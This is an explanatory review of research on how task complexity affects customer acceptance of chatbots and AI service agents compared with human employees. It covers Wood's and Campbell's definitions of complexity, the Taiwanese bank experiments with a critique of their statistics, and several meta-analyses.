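# Task complexity and customer acceptance of automated service agents: which requests need a person

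## What makes a customer request complex, and what is a boundary condition?

An automated service agent is software that deals with customers in place of an employee. Banks, airlines and retailers use these agents to answer questions, track parcels, change bookings and pay refunds, by text or by voice. Researchers in marketing and information systems study when customers accept them, using "acceptance" to mean either willingness to use an agent or satisfaction after using one. They commonly find that customers accept automation for simple requests and want a person for complex ones. How far this finding holds depends on what counts as complex and on the kind of software.

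### Who or what answers the customer

The scripted chatbot, the most limited kind, matches a customer's words to answers and menus that the firm prepared in advance. *AI customer service* (Xu, Shieh and colleagues, 2020) includes transcripts from a menu-driven chatbot of this type at a Taiwanese bank. When a customer asks what a new credit card requires, the chatbot returns an answer with a list of further topics to choose from. The bank's human agent responds to the same question by asking which kind of card the customer wants.

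An AI agent runs on a language model and can act in the firm's systems. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes software that looks up an order, applies the returns policy and then carries out "backend writes", meaning changes to the firm's records such as a refund, a cancellation or a new delivery address. A mistake by an AI agent can therefore cancel a customer's flight, whereas a mistake by a scripted chatbot is a wrong answer, which the customer may notice and ignore. Chatbots that use a language model to converse freely but cannot change a record fall between the two.

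AI also helps employees serve customers. Xu and colleagues, following earlier work by Ostrom, distinguish service that AI performs alone from service in which it supports an employee behind the scenes, or gives the employee and customer something extra, such as live translation. With an AI-assisted employee, the customer still deals with a person and may not know that software suggested the reply. In the remaining case, the employee works without AI.

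When people in a study rate "AI customer service" after using a menu-driven chatbot, their ratings may not apply to an agent that can issue a refund itself.

### Complexity in the task and in the customer's judgement

The standard definition of task complexity comes from organisational research. Wood, in *Task complexity* (1986), breaks every task into products (what the task should yield), required acts, and information cues (the facts a person must take in to perform those acts). Three dimensions of complexity follow:

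- Component complexity is the number of distinct acts and cues. Reporting the status of an order takes a couple of acts and a couple of cues: identify the customer, find the order, read out the status.
- Coordinative complexity concerns how acts depend on one another in timing and order. Chen and colleagues give the case of an early change to a record that makes a later, necessary change impossible.
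- Dynamic complexity arises when the acts, the cues or the links between them change while the work is under way, as when a customer switches the payment method after the agent has proposed an exchange.

Wood's dimensions suit tasks with a known right result. In a 1988 review of the same concept, Campbell looked instead at what makes the result hard to reach or identify. Campbell considered a task complex when several paths could lead to the outcome, when the person wants several outcomes at once, when pursuing one outcome interferes with another, or when nobody can be sure which path leads where. For example, a family whose holiday fell through may want both a refund and a replacement trip in the same week. Taking the refund could mean giving up the seats, and counting the steps in the request would miss most of that difficulty.

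Both definitions describe the task. Perceived complexity is how difficult the customer thinks the request is, which may be more or less than its actual complexity. Removing one passenger from a group booking sounds trivial to the caller, but it may involve fare rules, a shared payment and a seat allocation. The fee for using a card abroad may confuse a customer, even though one stored sentence answers the question. Prior knowledge explains part of the difference. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, a paper from educational psychology, attributes the complexity a learner experiences to the combination of how many pieces of information interact and what the learner already knows. The same airline request can therefore be harder for a first-time flyer than for a frequent flyer.

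Researchers usually measure perceived complexity with a short questionnaire, and its wording affects the score. Xu and colleagues asked for agreement with three statements: that the question is complicated, that it is difficult to understand, and that the customer needs to think through the answer to understand it fully. The last statement is about the reply as much as the request, so a muddled answer to an easy question would raise the score.

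### Four demands behind one word

Even a careful measure of task complexity leaves out much of what people mean when they call a request complex. They ordinarily use the word for four demands without separating them.

*Reasoning* is the demand that Wood and Campbell describe: steps, dependencies, competing goals and uncertainty. *Emotion* is the need to recognise how the customer feels and respond to it. In *Brave new world*, Wirtz, Patterson and colleagues (2018) sort services on a grid, with cognitive difficulty on one axis and emotional and social difficulty on the other. Their grid contradicts the rule that complex requests need people. They expect machines to take over insurance and stockbroking, which are cognitively complex but call for little personal contact. They leave service recovery, the work of putting things right after a failure, mostly to people, even though they class it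 as cognitively simple.

*Stakes* are how much harm a wrong result does and how hard it is to undo. They can be high even when the reasoning is trivial. Cancelling a ticket, for example, may take one click, but the customer may permanently lose the fare. Stakes can also differ between the firm and the customer, since a refund paid in error harms the firm and pleases the customer.

*Authority* is permission to depart from the standard rule. Wirtz and colleagues contrast the "rule-bound limits" of robots with employees who sometimes bend company rules to accommodate a customer, and they suggest that customers find it easier to trust someone who might make such an exception. But the firm decides whether its staff or software have this authority. Wirtz and colleagues also describe employees in low-paid service roles as having little discretion. A firm could let its software approve refunds up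 to a fixed sum while requiring its call-centre staff to ask a supervisor, and a customer who insisted on a person would then reach someone with less power to help.

Four requests show how the demands separate. The ratings are rough judgements about a typical case.

| Request | Reasoning | Emotion | Stakes | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | Low | Low | Low | None |
| "Exchange this if you have my size, otherwise refund me" | High | Low | Medium | Low, if policy covers both outcomes |
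| Complaint after a ruined trip | Medium | High | High | High |
| "Can you give me a discount?" | Low | Low | Low for one customer, larger for the firm if everyone asks | High |

The exchange is hard because the agent must check stock, remember the fallback instruction, attach the right item to the right order and make only one of two changes. Chen and colleagues call this operational coupling. Nobody is upset, and nobody has to break a rule. The discount request, by contrast, has one step and is easy to understand, but someone must decide whether the firm will give up the money.

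The ruined trip makes all four demands. The "simple" label that Wirtz and colleagues give to service recovery seems to understate the difficulty here, because working out which of three companies caused a missed connection, and what each owes, takes analysis. The ratings also depend on circumstances. "Where is my order?" becomes an emotional, high-stakes question if the order is a wedding dress and the wedding is on Saturday.

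### Task types and task-technology fit

Huang and Rust's *Artificial Intelligence in Service* (2018) presents the best-known scheme for sorting service work by what a machine can do. It distinguishes four kinds of intelligence that tasks require. Mechanical tasks are routine and repetitive. Analytical tasks may be complex, but they are systematic and predictable, so an agent can solve them using rules or patterns in data. Intuitive tasks are unusual, depend on context, and call for creative or holistic judgement. Empathetic tasks require an agent to recognise, respond to and influence other people's emotions.

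One job usually requires all four kinds of skill. Huang and Rust list call-centre work among the jobs that need mostly mechanical skills, yet they also divide it into giving scripted responses to simple issues (mechanical), analysing the customer's problem (analytical), understanding why the customer is complaining (intuitive) and calming them down (empathetic). This is why they claim that AI replaces tasks before it replaces jobs. A firm that follows them would ask which parts of complaint handling to automate instead of treating it as a single task.

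Huang and Rust also argue that AI takes over the four types in order, from mechanical to empathetic. In their mathematical model, the share of workers still doing mechanical tasks after time *t* is e^(−*kt*), where *k* is the rate of replacement. Each later type follows the same curve from a later starting date. The model implies that intuitive and empathetic skills become relatively more important for human workers as machines take over the rest. That conclusion depends on the order of the starting dates, which Huang and Rust assume and support with examples.

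Language models have made Huang and Rust's ordering of skills less tidy. They now write sympathetic replies easily, yet Chen and colleagues still saw reason to add checks for AI agents handling exchanges with several linked steps, which is largely analytical work. The scheme also leaves out stakes and authority. Negotiation is hard to place in it, because Huang and Rust list negotiating as an empathetic skill but mention negotiating with customers when discussing how workers can protect themselves by strengthening intuitive skills.

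Such schemes rest on the broader idea of task-technology fit, the degree to which a technology helps a person carry out their tasks. In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, Goodhue and Thompson (1995) argued that a technology improves someone's performance only if the person uses it and it suits the work. They tested the core of the model on more than 600 people in two companies and found moderate support. They measured how non-routine tasks were and how much they depended on other work, which is close to what Wood meant by complexity. Applied to customer service, the idea predicts that a scripted chatbot should do well on order status and badly on the conditional exchange, and that a more capable agent should be able to handle more complex requests.

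The evidence supports only cautious use of the theory. According to Newcastle University's guide to it, fit explained 14 per cent of the variation in perceived performance in the original study but only 2 per cent of the variation in use. The technology acceptance model, a rival theory based on how useful and easy to use people believe a system to be, explained about 40 per cent of the variation in use. Many later studies only ask people whether a technology suits their tasks, and those who say yes can be expected to say they would use it too. Goodhue and Thompson also wrote about people using information systems for their own work, whereas a customer did not choose the firm's chatbot and may use it once a year.

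### Moderators, mediators and a worked example

If fit matters, the effect of replacing an employee with software should differ from one request to another. A variable that changes the size or direction of an effect is a moderator. Management researchers also use the term "boundary conditions", which Busse, Kach and Wagner (2017), in *Boundary Conditions*, describe as the "who, where, when" of a theory. Xu and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, which is usually harmless, but "boundary condition" is slightly broader because it can include limits that nobody measured. For example, a study done before AI agents could issue refunds has that period as a boundary condition, even if its data include no variable for it.

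Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 200 people to four groups of 50. Each group reads about a simple or a complex request that either an automated agent or an employee handles, and each person rates their willingness to use the service from 1 to 7. These scores are invented:

| | Automated agent | Employee | Automated minus employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 5.6 | 5.0 | +0.6 |
| Complex request | 3.8 | 5.4 | −1.6 |

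The difference between the machine and the person is +0.6 for simple requests and −1.6 for complex ones. The interaction is −1.6 − (+0.6) = −2.2, so moving from a simple to a complex request shifts the comparison 2.2 points against the machine. Customers favor the machine for simple requests and the person for complex ones, so the average of the two rows, −0.5, misdescribes both as a mild dislike of automation.

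In this table the preference reverses, but an interaction alone does not prove a reversal. If both automated scores were one point lower, at 4.6 and 2.8, the differences would be −0.4 and −2.6. The interaction would still be −2.2, but people would prefer the employee in both rows. To show a reversal, a researcher must show that each row's difference is real and that the two have opposite signs. The evidence for a reversal can be much weaker than the evidence for an interaction. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the +0.6 preference for the automated agent on simple requests is only two standard errors from zero, while the interaction is about five.

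A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. An obvious candidate here is the customer's belief about who can solve the problem. Suppose that, for complex requests, people rate the automated agent's ability 2 points below the employee's, and that each point of perceived ability goes with 0.6 points of willingness. That belief then accounts for 1.2 points (2 × 0.6) of the 1.6-point deficit, and something else accounts for the other 0.4. If people rate the automated agent's ability half a point higher than the employee's for simple requests, the same belief gives the agent a 0.3-point advantage. Complexity has then changed the mediator's contribution by 1.5 points, which is about two thirds of the interaction. Statisticians call this moderated mediation, and Xu and colleagues tested it at the bank.

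The experimenter assigned the agent and the request at random, so the interaction is a causal result. The evidence on beliefs is weaker because the experimenter did not assign them. People who like technology may both rate the chatbot as capable and be willing to use it, in which case the 0.6 would overstate the effect of changing someone's belief.

Random assignment also does not show which feature of a complex request caused the effect. If the simple request was about order status and the complex one about a ruined trip, the −2.2 is the joint effect of more reasoning, more emotion, higher stakes and a greater need for authority, and no analysis of those four cells can separate these factors. To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experimenter would have to vary, for example, the number of conditions attached to an exchange while holding the customer's mood, the sum at risk and the refund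 policy constant.

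## Do customers turn to people when a request is complex?

In the most direct test of the common finding, Xu and colleagues ran three studies in which people put the same questions to the chatbot of Cathay United Bank in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and to an employee on the bank's live chat. Both services were real, so participants rated conversations they had just had, not imagined ones. Some began with the chatbot and others with the employee, and the order made no detectable difference.

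### Three studies at a Taiwanese bank

The 51 participants in the first study asked what to do if they lost a credit card abroad, what a new card requires, and whether the card earns a discount in restaurants. They then rated four statements about their intention to use each service, such as whether they would recommend it, from 1 to 7. Intention to use averaged 5.97 for the chatbot and 3.97 for the employee.

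The second study used the same three questions with 181 people, and the averages were 5.12 for the chatbot and 4.69 for the human agent. The chatbot's lead was 0.43 points, down from 2 in the first study. Xu and colleagues count both results as support for the same hypothesis, but the drop makes it hard to say how large the preference is. The second study also measured perceived problem-solving ability, meaning whether participants thought the service understood the problem, could respond to it, gave useful answers and was capable overall.

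The third study varied complexity. Its 100 participants imagined that they were going abroad next month and worried about losing their card. Each received one of two sets of questions and put that set to both the chatbot and the employee:

- The complex set asked how to calculate the minimum monthly payment, how to get a cash advance abroad, and what extra fees apply abroad.
- The simple set asked what a new card requires, what to do when a card expires, and how long an application takes.

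For simple questions, participants thought the chatbot was better at solving problems than the employee and were more willing to use it. For complex questions, they favoured the employee on both measures. The interactions between agent and complexity were very large, with F values of 59.59 for problem-solving ability and 81.10 for usage intention. F compares the size of an effect with the noise around it, and in a study of this size anything above about 4 is statistically significant.

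Xu and colleagues don't report a separate test of the preference at each level of complexity, so the reversal is less certain, but their averages allow a rough reconstruction. Across both sets of questions, usage intention averaged 5.00 for the chatbot and 4.36 for the employee. If the two groups of participants were equal in size, the chatbot's lead on simple questions exceeded the employee's lead on complex ones by about 1.3 points. If each person's two ratings were also unrelated, the reported spreads and F value imply that the chatbot led by about 1.9 points on simple questions and the employee by about 0.65 points on complex ones. The smaller lead would still be about three standard errors from zero. The preference therefore probably does reverse, but the preference for the chatbot on simple questions was much stronger than the preference for the employee on complex ones.

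### What made the complex questions complex

The complex questions were not very complex by Wood's definition. The bank could answer the question about fees from a list. The minimum payment needs a formula, and the cash advance depends on whether the customer has already activated that function. Nobody in the study was angry or had lost money, and no answer required an exception to the rules. The result therefore concerns requests for somewhat technical information and provides no evidence about complaints or haggling.

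The chatbot was also limited. The journal received the manuscript in November 2019, so the software is at least that old. In the published transcript about cash advances, the chatbot tells the customer to activate the function before travelling and offers two menu options. It then mentions "verification", and the customer has to ask what that means. The employee explains that the function works immediately if the customer has already set it up, and offers to set it up if not. Because the chatbot only gave instructions while the employee offered to do the task, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the question's difficulty from the effect of the agent's ability to act on it.

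Participants' own ratings of complexity also depended on who had answered:

| Perceived complexity (1 to 7) | Chatbot answered | Employee answered |
|---|---|---|
| Complex questions | 5.71 | 4.28 |
| Simple questions | 2.37 | 2.23 |

The complex questions were the same in both columns, but people rated them 1.43 points harder after the chatbot replied. The scale partly measures the quality of the reply, so some of what the study calls complexity is a result of poor service.

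Xu and colleagues assigned the question sets at random, so the change of questions still caused the change in preference. But the cause may have been this chatbot's weak replies to three particular questions, and with a better chatbot, preference might have changed less or not at all. Xu and colleagues also advise banks to open each chat with two or three short questions that gauge complexity, then send the customer to software or a person. The ratings complicate this advice, because customers cannot report in advance a difficulty that appears only once the reply arrives.

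Speed may account for much of the chatbot's lead on simple questions. To check that the two services differed as intended, Xu and colleagues asked whether each one responded immediately, gave a solution immediately and replied logically. In the third study, the chatbot scored 6.08 and the employee 3.94. People found the chatbot quicker and more logical, but the scores don't show whether they cared that it was software, and an employee who replied within seconds might have done just as well.

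### Errors in the published analysis

Xu and colleagues' paper also contains statistical errors. The errors described here are in the version the journal posted online in May 2020. The final version, in the fourth issue of that year's volume, may correct some of them.

Several of the paper's reported results look like mistakes. The text states that participants found the chatbot more effective at solving problems, but the averages printed beside that claim are 5.21 for the chatbot and 5.50 for the employee. For usage intention, the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the overall difference between the two services, but the F value of 4.34 corresponds to about 0.04. One confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 0.42, which is impossible because the lower limit exceeds the upper one. The 1.11 may be a misprint for 0.11. None of this affects the two large interactions, whose F values agree with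 the effect sizes printed next to them.

The analysis of why preferences reversed has a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that people want the employee for complex questions because they think the employee is better able to solve them. For that to be true, complexity must change how the type of agent affects perceived problem-solving ability. The F value of 59.59 indicates a very large change, but the regression table, which is supposed to describe the same data, puts the interaction at 0.07, which is not statistically significant.

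The indirect effects, meaning the part of the influence on usage intention that runs through perceived ability, have the same problem. They come from multiplying two regression coefficients:

- For simple questions, 0.49 × 0.50 is about 0.24.
- For complex questions, (0.49 + 0.07) × 0.50 is about 0.28.

These numbers are both positive and almost equal. If perceived ability explained the reversal, one should be positive and the other negative, because the chatbot seemed more able on simple questions and less able on complex ones.

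A likely explanation is that the regression did not compare the chatbot with the employee. Each of the 100 participants rated two services, but the regression has only one row per person. The variable labelled "online customer service" may instead be the three-statement scale about speed and logic. The second study's results also suggest this. Its direct comparison of chatbot and employee gave a t value of 2.17 for usage intention, but its mediation analysis reports 9.37 for what should be the same effect. If this reading is right, the regressions show only that people who found a service quick and logical also thought it capable and wanted to use it, which would be true of almost any service.

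Despite these criticisms, the reversal in stated intention holds for six questions at one bank and a chatbot with little power to act. Perceived ability also reversed. This fits the explanation that Xu and colleagues favour, but their mediation analysis does not establish it.

### Complexity when no employee is on offer

Other studies examine how complexity changes people's reactions to a chatbot without comparing it with an employee. In *Exploring consumers' response to text-based chatbots in e-commerce*, Cheng, Bao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 299 people in China, most of them under 35, about shopping chatbots they had used. The researchers examined whether complexity weakens the link between a chatbot's manner and the customer's trust in it.

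For a task of average complexity, trust was 0.275 points higher for each extra point of perceived friendliness. That figure fell by 0.073 with each extra point of complexity, so friendliness was still linked to trust on fairly hard tasks, but less strongly. Perceived empathy had a stronger link with trust, at 0.527, and complexity made no detectable difference to that link. Cheng and colleagues suggest that customers with a hard task care more about whether the chatbot can solve it than about its manner. The empathy result fits that suggestion because a competent but cold chatbot could score well on their empathy scale, which measures whether chatbots understand specific needs, give individual attention and are available at convenient times.

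The direction of the friendliness result is uncertain. All three statements in the complexity scale describe easy tasks, for example that they are "simple and uncomplicated", so a high score means low complexity unless the scale was reversed. Cheng and colleagues do not mention reversing it. If they did not, the result means that friendliness matters less for simple tasks.

The survey also does not show whether customers with complex requests want a person. One of its statements is about preferring human customer service, but it is part of a scale of resistance to chatbots, which Cheng and colleagues related to trust and not to complexity. They name service recovery and price negotiation in their introduction as demanding requests that need employees, but they collected no data on either.

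Casadei, Schlögl and Bergmann (2023), in *Chatbots for Robotic Process Automation*, nonetheless draw from this survey the conclusion that customers prefer human help with complex activities. Their own experiment is more informative about what people find complex. Robotic process automation is software that carries out routine office procedures, and the idea was to let customers start such procedures by chatting. The researchers built a chatbot for an imaginary hotel stay in Vienna and gave 277 people four tasks, which they had designed to get steadily harder:

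1. Get the answer to a simple question.
2. Find out how to lower the room temperature, which the chatbot explained in one long message about thermostat settings.
3. Arrange a late check-out or an extra night in three steps: give the room number, ask what is available, and confirm.
4. Solve a problem that required human assistance.

Participants then ranked the tasks from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest). The tasks meant to be easiest and hardest were ranked that way, with averages of 1.42 and 3.82. Contrary to the planned order, participants ranked the three-step booking (2.13) as easier than the single long answer (2.47), although the booking involved more acts and decisions. Casadei and colleagues infer that reading and interpreting a long message took more effort than following a few short steps.

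Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice could have made the booking feel easier. Still, the ranking and the bank data both show that part of the difficulty customers perceive comes from the reply. A firm could make the thermostat question feel simpler by splitting up the answer, without changing what the guest needs to know.

The more complex people found a task, the less they trusted the chatbot's answers to be correct (correlation −0.62) and the less satisfied they were with the effort required (−0.50). The fourth task probably inflates these figures, because it was the hardest and the only one the chatbot could not finish alone. People may have trusted the chatbot less simply because it needed help.

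After the tasks, 37 participants commented on whether they would use such a chatbot again. Eighteen said it would depend on the task. Ten preferred a person, without criticising the chatbot's ability. Nine preferred the chatbot, most often because they wanted to avoid talking to anyone. These shares mean little because so few people volunteered comments, but about half of them held a preference that did not depend on complexity.

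### Chatbots against shopping apps

*Chatbot commerce*, by Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues, compared chatbots with ordinary mobile apps and found that complexity mattered a good deal, even though both options were software. If complex requests make people want human contact, complexity should matter less in such a comparison. The participants, recruited at a public university and nearly all aged 25 or under, booked either restaurants or train tickets. Each completed three tasks with both a chatbot and an app, then chose between the two.

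The simplest task, such as finding the nearest restaurant, had one criterion. A harder one, such as choosing a restaurant for a family reunion, had several, including price, space and type of food. In the last task, two people in separate rooms had to agree on a booking that suited both.

| Task | Chose the chatbot | Chose the app |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion, alone | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Several criteria, alone | 36.3% | 63.7% |
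| Several criteria, in pairs | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The first two rows show a reversal similar to the one at the bank, except that the alternative to the chatbot was an app rather than an employee. Participants gave practical reasons in interviews. The chatbot offered two or three suggestions, which were enough for picking the nearest restaurant but too few for weighing price against space and reviews. Most people booking trains also got search errors because the chatbot could not interpret the different formats in which they typed dates, times and destinations. Some of the apparent demand for a person at the bank could also have been demand for anything that worked better than the chatbot.

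The third row is an exception to the rule that harder requests drive people away from chatbots. Hsu and colleagues expected shopping in pairs to be more demanding, since two people must reconcile their preferences, yet the chatbot's share rose by 13 percentage points. This was because the service placed the chatbot inside the pair's group chat, where both people saw the same options and could discuss them, whereas with the apps they had to copy information back and forth. Even then, the two members of a pair made different choices in about a quarter of cases.

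The exact percentages are uncertain. Hsu and colleagues report that 43.7 per cent of all choices went to apps and 25.6 per cent to chatbots, but their tables divide the same choices exactly in half. Participants could also answer "either" or "neither", which may account for the missing 30.7 per cent, but the paper does not explain how those answers were counted in the tables. The direction of the differences is more credible than their size, particularly because the interviews support it.

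### Tests with language models

The chatbots in these studies made errors that language models now largely avoid, such as misreading a date. Nobody appears to have repeated the bank experiment with a language-model agent, so it is unknown whether the reversal would still occur for questions about card fees.

The closest recent evidence comes from factories and similar workplaces. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot built on a language model with a dashboard of charts and figures, each used to help people make industrial decisions at three levels of complexity. On the simplest task, people reported a workload 1.74 units higher with the dashboard than with the chatbot. The gap shrank to 0.91 on the middle task and 0.78 on the hardest, though the difference between those two could be due to chance. Complexity greatly reduced the chatbot's advantage, but people still found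 the chatbot easier at every level. The result applies only loosely to customer service, because the users were doing industrial tasks and had no human adviser as an alternative.

Wu (2026) and Zhenyu Zhu, economists at the University of Hong Kong, are running a trial that compares a language-model agent with human agents. The trial, registered in July as *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, consists of three experiments run with a customer service company. They vary how many kinds of task an agent must handle, from answering factual product questions to persuading a customer to buy. Hired students play the customers, following cards that specify what to ask for. The plan assigns 654 enquiries to the AI agent and 574 to human agents. The registration lists no results yet.

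The students in the trial are not told whether a person or software is answering, so their beliefs about machines cannot affect their ratings. This makes the comparison of performance fair, but the trial cannot show whether customers who know they are dealing with software would ask for a person.

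## What do the pooled studies say about task type and acceptance?

The experiments on banking, hotel and shopping chatbots each tested one or two pieces of software on a handful of requests. A meta-analysis combines many such studies by converting their results to the same scale and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers then test for moderators, which are factors that change the size of an effect, such as whether the task was embarrassing.

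### How to read an average

Studies usually report the effect as *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. If people rate a chatbot 5.0 and an employee 5.3 on average, and the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is −0.2. A negative value means that people responded better to the employee. Some researchers instead report a correlation, *r*, which is about half of *d* for small effects.

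Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, convert *d* into the probability that a randomly chosen rating of the AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the person. The formula is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their average *d* across 287 results is −0.15, which gives a probability of 46 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no preference.

The studies behind an average can also disagree, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Li and colleagues estimated that 93.3 per cent of the variation between their results went beyond what chance would produce (a measure called *I*²). The middle half of their results ran from −0.425 to +0.260, so more than a quarter favoured the AI. Because the results vary this much, the average is a poor guide to any particular request.

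### How large is the preference for people?

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It pools 943 results from 327 experiments with 281,954 participants, comparing human employees with robots, chatbots and algorithms (software that turns one input into an output, such as a loan decision). The average *r* was −0.127, or a *d* of about −0.26, which means the automated agent had a 43 per cent chance of being rated higher than the human. Chatbots were close to the average (−0.122), robots did worse (−0.167) and algorithms did slightly better (−0.105).

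Three of the same researchers extended that dataset in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026). The extended dataset contains 1,191 results, of which 999 compare automated agents with people and the rest relate one customer response to another. *The Robot–Human Paradox* (de Oliveira Santini, Lim and colleagues, 2025) covers a smaller collection of 62 studies with 19,668 participants, and its "robots" include chatbots and recommendation software.

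Two other projects have published less detail. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, pooled 468 results from 82,751 participants and found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average, but the abstract does not give the size of the difference. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter* (2025), covers 170 studies with 63,376 participants and also looks at people and AI working together. The University of Sheffield has embargoed the full text until April 2027, and the public abstract gives no averages.

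| Meta-analysis | Average difference, automated minus human (*d*) | Closest measure of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gelbrich and colleagues | −0.26 across all responses | Logical analysis required; level of expertise |
| Li and colleagues | −0.15 across all responses | Moral judgement; sensitive personal data |
| de Oliveira Santini and colleagues | Satisfaction −0.06, intention −0.17, positive emotion −0.35 | Complexity itself, low or high |
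| Miederer and colleagues | Intentions towards the firm −0.27 | Three kinds of task-related risk |
| Srinivasa Raja and colleagues | Negative, size not stated in the abstract | Risk level of the industry |
| Jiang | Behaviour better with AI, attitudes mixed | Objective tasks versus tasks needing warmth |

The values for Gelbrich and Miederer are conversions from *r*.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as a response. Gelbrich and colleagues include ratings of how humanlike the agent seemed, for which *r* was −0.380. Customers may notice that a chatbot is not human without minding. Their *r* for appraisals of the firm, such as satisfaction with it, was −0.074, or a *d* of −0.15, the same as the average that Li and colleagues found. Gelbrich and colleagues also correct for imprecise questionnaires, which makes every effect somewhat larger.

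The teams also compared different things. Of Li and colleagues' 287 results, 117 concern AI that helps professionals, for example in courts and hiring. Srinivasa Raja and colleagues mix cases where AI replaced a person with cases where a firm added AI to a process that had none, so their average is only partly a comparison with employees. The six projects are also not independent confirmations, because they draw on the same literature and, in Miederer's case, largely on the same data.

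Still, every numerical average difference in the table is negative and small. Customers prefer people on average, but this preference is far weaker than the effects of changing the task in single experiments.

### Does complexity change the preference?

Only de Oliveira Santini and colleagues tested the effect of complexity itself. Two researchers classed the task in each study as low or high in complexity, but the method section does not define the two levels. For low-complexity tasks, customers' intentions were about the same with an automated agent as with a person (*d* = −0.06, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.16 to 0.04). For high-complexity tasks, they were lower with the automated agent (*d* = −0.32, −0.55 to −0.10). If we picked one customer served by an automated agent and one served by a person at random, the chance that the first gave the higher rating would be about 48 per cent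 for low-complexity tasks and 41 per cent for high-complexity tasks.

This supports half of the common finding. People lean towards a person for complex tasks, but are roughly indifferent for simple ones. Customers of the Taiwanese bank strongly preferred the chatbot for simple questions, but that preference may therefore be particular to that service.

Task complexity made no detectable difference to satisfaction (*p* = 0.675). It appeared to matter for positive emotion, where *d* was −0.28 for simple tasks and −0.51 for complex ones, but that result is fragile because the analysis fits six moderators to only 16 results and the printed test statistic is −1.78, whereas the printed coefficient and standard error imply −2.34. The printed figures for intention are consistent with one another.

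Even the result for intention is a comparison between studies, which were not randomly assigned to complex or simple tasks. Experiments on complex tasks may have differed in other ways, such as using healthcare settings. The analysis adjusts for sector, but only by dividing studies into product-oriented and service-oriented. That division mattered at least as much as complexity. The *d* for intention was −0.02 in product-oriented sectors such as electronics and retail, and −0.33 in service-oriented sectors such as hospitality and healthcare.

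Gelbrich and colleagues rated each task from 1 to 9 on how far it required someone to analyse a problem logically and find a solution. They did not code complexity itself, but this rating is close to the reasoning part of it. How much reasoning a task required made no detectable difference to how people responded to chatbots, robots or algorithms. The study also noted whether the agent filled a role that normally demands high qualifications, such as a doctor's. Such roles made responses to algorithms worse, by 0.149 on the *r* scale, but had no detectable effect for chatbots.

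The estimate for high-expertise roles is too imprecise to rule out that reasoning matters for chatbots. It is −0.016 with a standard error of 0.151, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.31 to +0.28. That range includes effects larger than the average preference for people.

Results were similar for tasks that require empathy. Gelbrich and colleagues expected chatbots to do worse on tasks that require understanding emotions. The estimate was negative, at −0.022 for each point on the nine-point scale, but not statistically significant. In Aalborg University's announcement of the study, co-author Holger Roschk nonetheless recommends keeping people where empathy, spontaneity and awareness of the situation are especially necessary. His advice may be sound, but the pooled chatbot results don't establish it.

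### Embarrassment, bad news and risk

The clearest case for a chatbot is an embarrassing request, such as buying an antifungal treatment. Gelbrich and colleagues predict an *r* of +0.281 in favour of the chatbot, or about a 66 per cent chance that it gets the higher rating. De Oliveira Santini and colleagues also found that embarrassment helps, but their figures show little difference between machines and people (*d* = −0.01 for intention), although they write in their abstract that robots outperform humans. The two results may differ because De Oliveira Santini and colleagues included a wider mix of machines, since Gelbrich and colleagues found no such benefit for physical robots.

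Bad outcomes also weaken the preference for people. When the outcome was unfavourable to the customer, the predicted *r* for chatbots was +0.074, compared with −0.100 in the average case. Unfavourable outcomes here include both service failures and refusals, such as a rejected loan application. A firm can use this finding to judge who should deliver bad news, but not who should fix the problem.

Miederer and colleagues examined risk more closely. They coded whether a task carried each of three kinds:

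- Functional risk is the chance that the result falls short of what the customer expected, as with financial advice.
- Psychological risk is the chance of harm to the customer's comfort or self-esteem, as when a pupil gives a tutor the wrong answer.
- Social risk is the chance of losing status in front of bystanders.

They then compared how competent and warm the automated agent and a person seemed. The values below can be read like correlations, and a negative value means that the automated agent seemed less competent or less warm.

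| Kind of risk | Competence, without the risk | Competence, with it | Warmth, without the risk | Warmth, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | −0.167 | −0.057 | −0.233 | −0.258 |
| Psychological | −0.163 | +0.026 | −0.266 | −0.189 |
| Social | −0.141 | −0.418 | −0.199 | −0.375 |

Functional and psychological risk reduced the machine's disadvantage in competence, and only social risk increased it. This is evidence against the idea that people always want a person when something could go wrong. Social risk also matters little in most customer service by text or phone, where nobody else is watching.

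But these are perceptions of the agent, and a customer who thinks a chatbot is competent may still ask for a person. Functional risk is also an imprecise measure of stakes, because almost any request can turn out worse than expected, often with little harm done. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat each pooled correlation as if it came from one large sample, without accounting for how much results vary between studies.

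Srinivasa Raja and colleagues report that customers respond more negatively to AI in industries with a higher baseline risk, which looks like the opposite result. The two findings can both be true, because an industry such as healthcare may be risky overall while many of its tasks, such as booking an appointment, are not. The two teams also measured different responses. A firm can't tell from either result whether raising the sum at stake in a request would change the customer's preference for a person or an automated agent.

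Li and colleagues come closer to isolating individual features of the request. Acceptance was lower for tasks involving moral judgement (*d* = 0.204 lower) and for those involving sensitive personal data (0.228 lower). A request to correct a medical record could be easy to carry out and still involve sensitive data. They detected no difference in acceptance when a task could harm people other than the user.

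### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers who rate automated agents lower still act much as they do with people. For intentions towards the agent, such as using it, *r* was −0.217, and for intentions towards the firm it was −0.120. For actual behaviour, such as choosing an agent or buying something, the averages ranged from −0.038 to −0.014, and none differed detectably from zero. They conclude that automated agents are equivalent to people in how customers behave.

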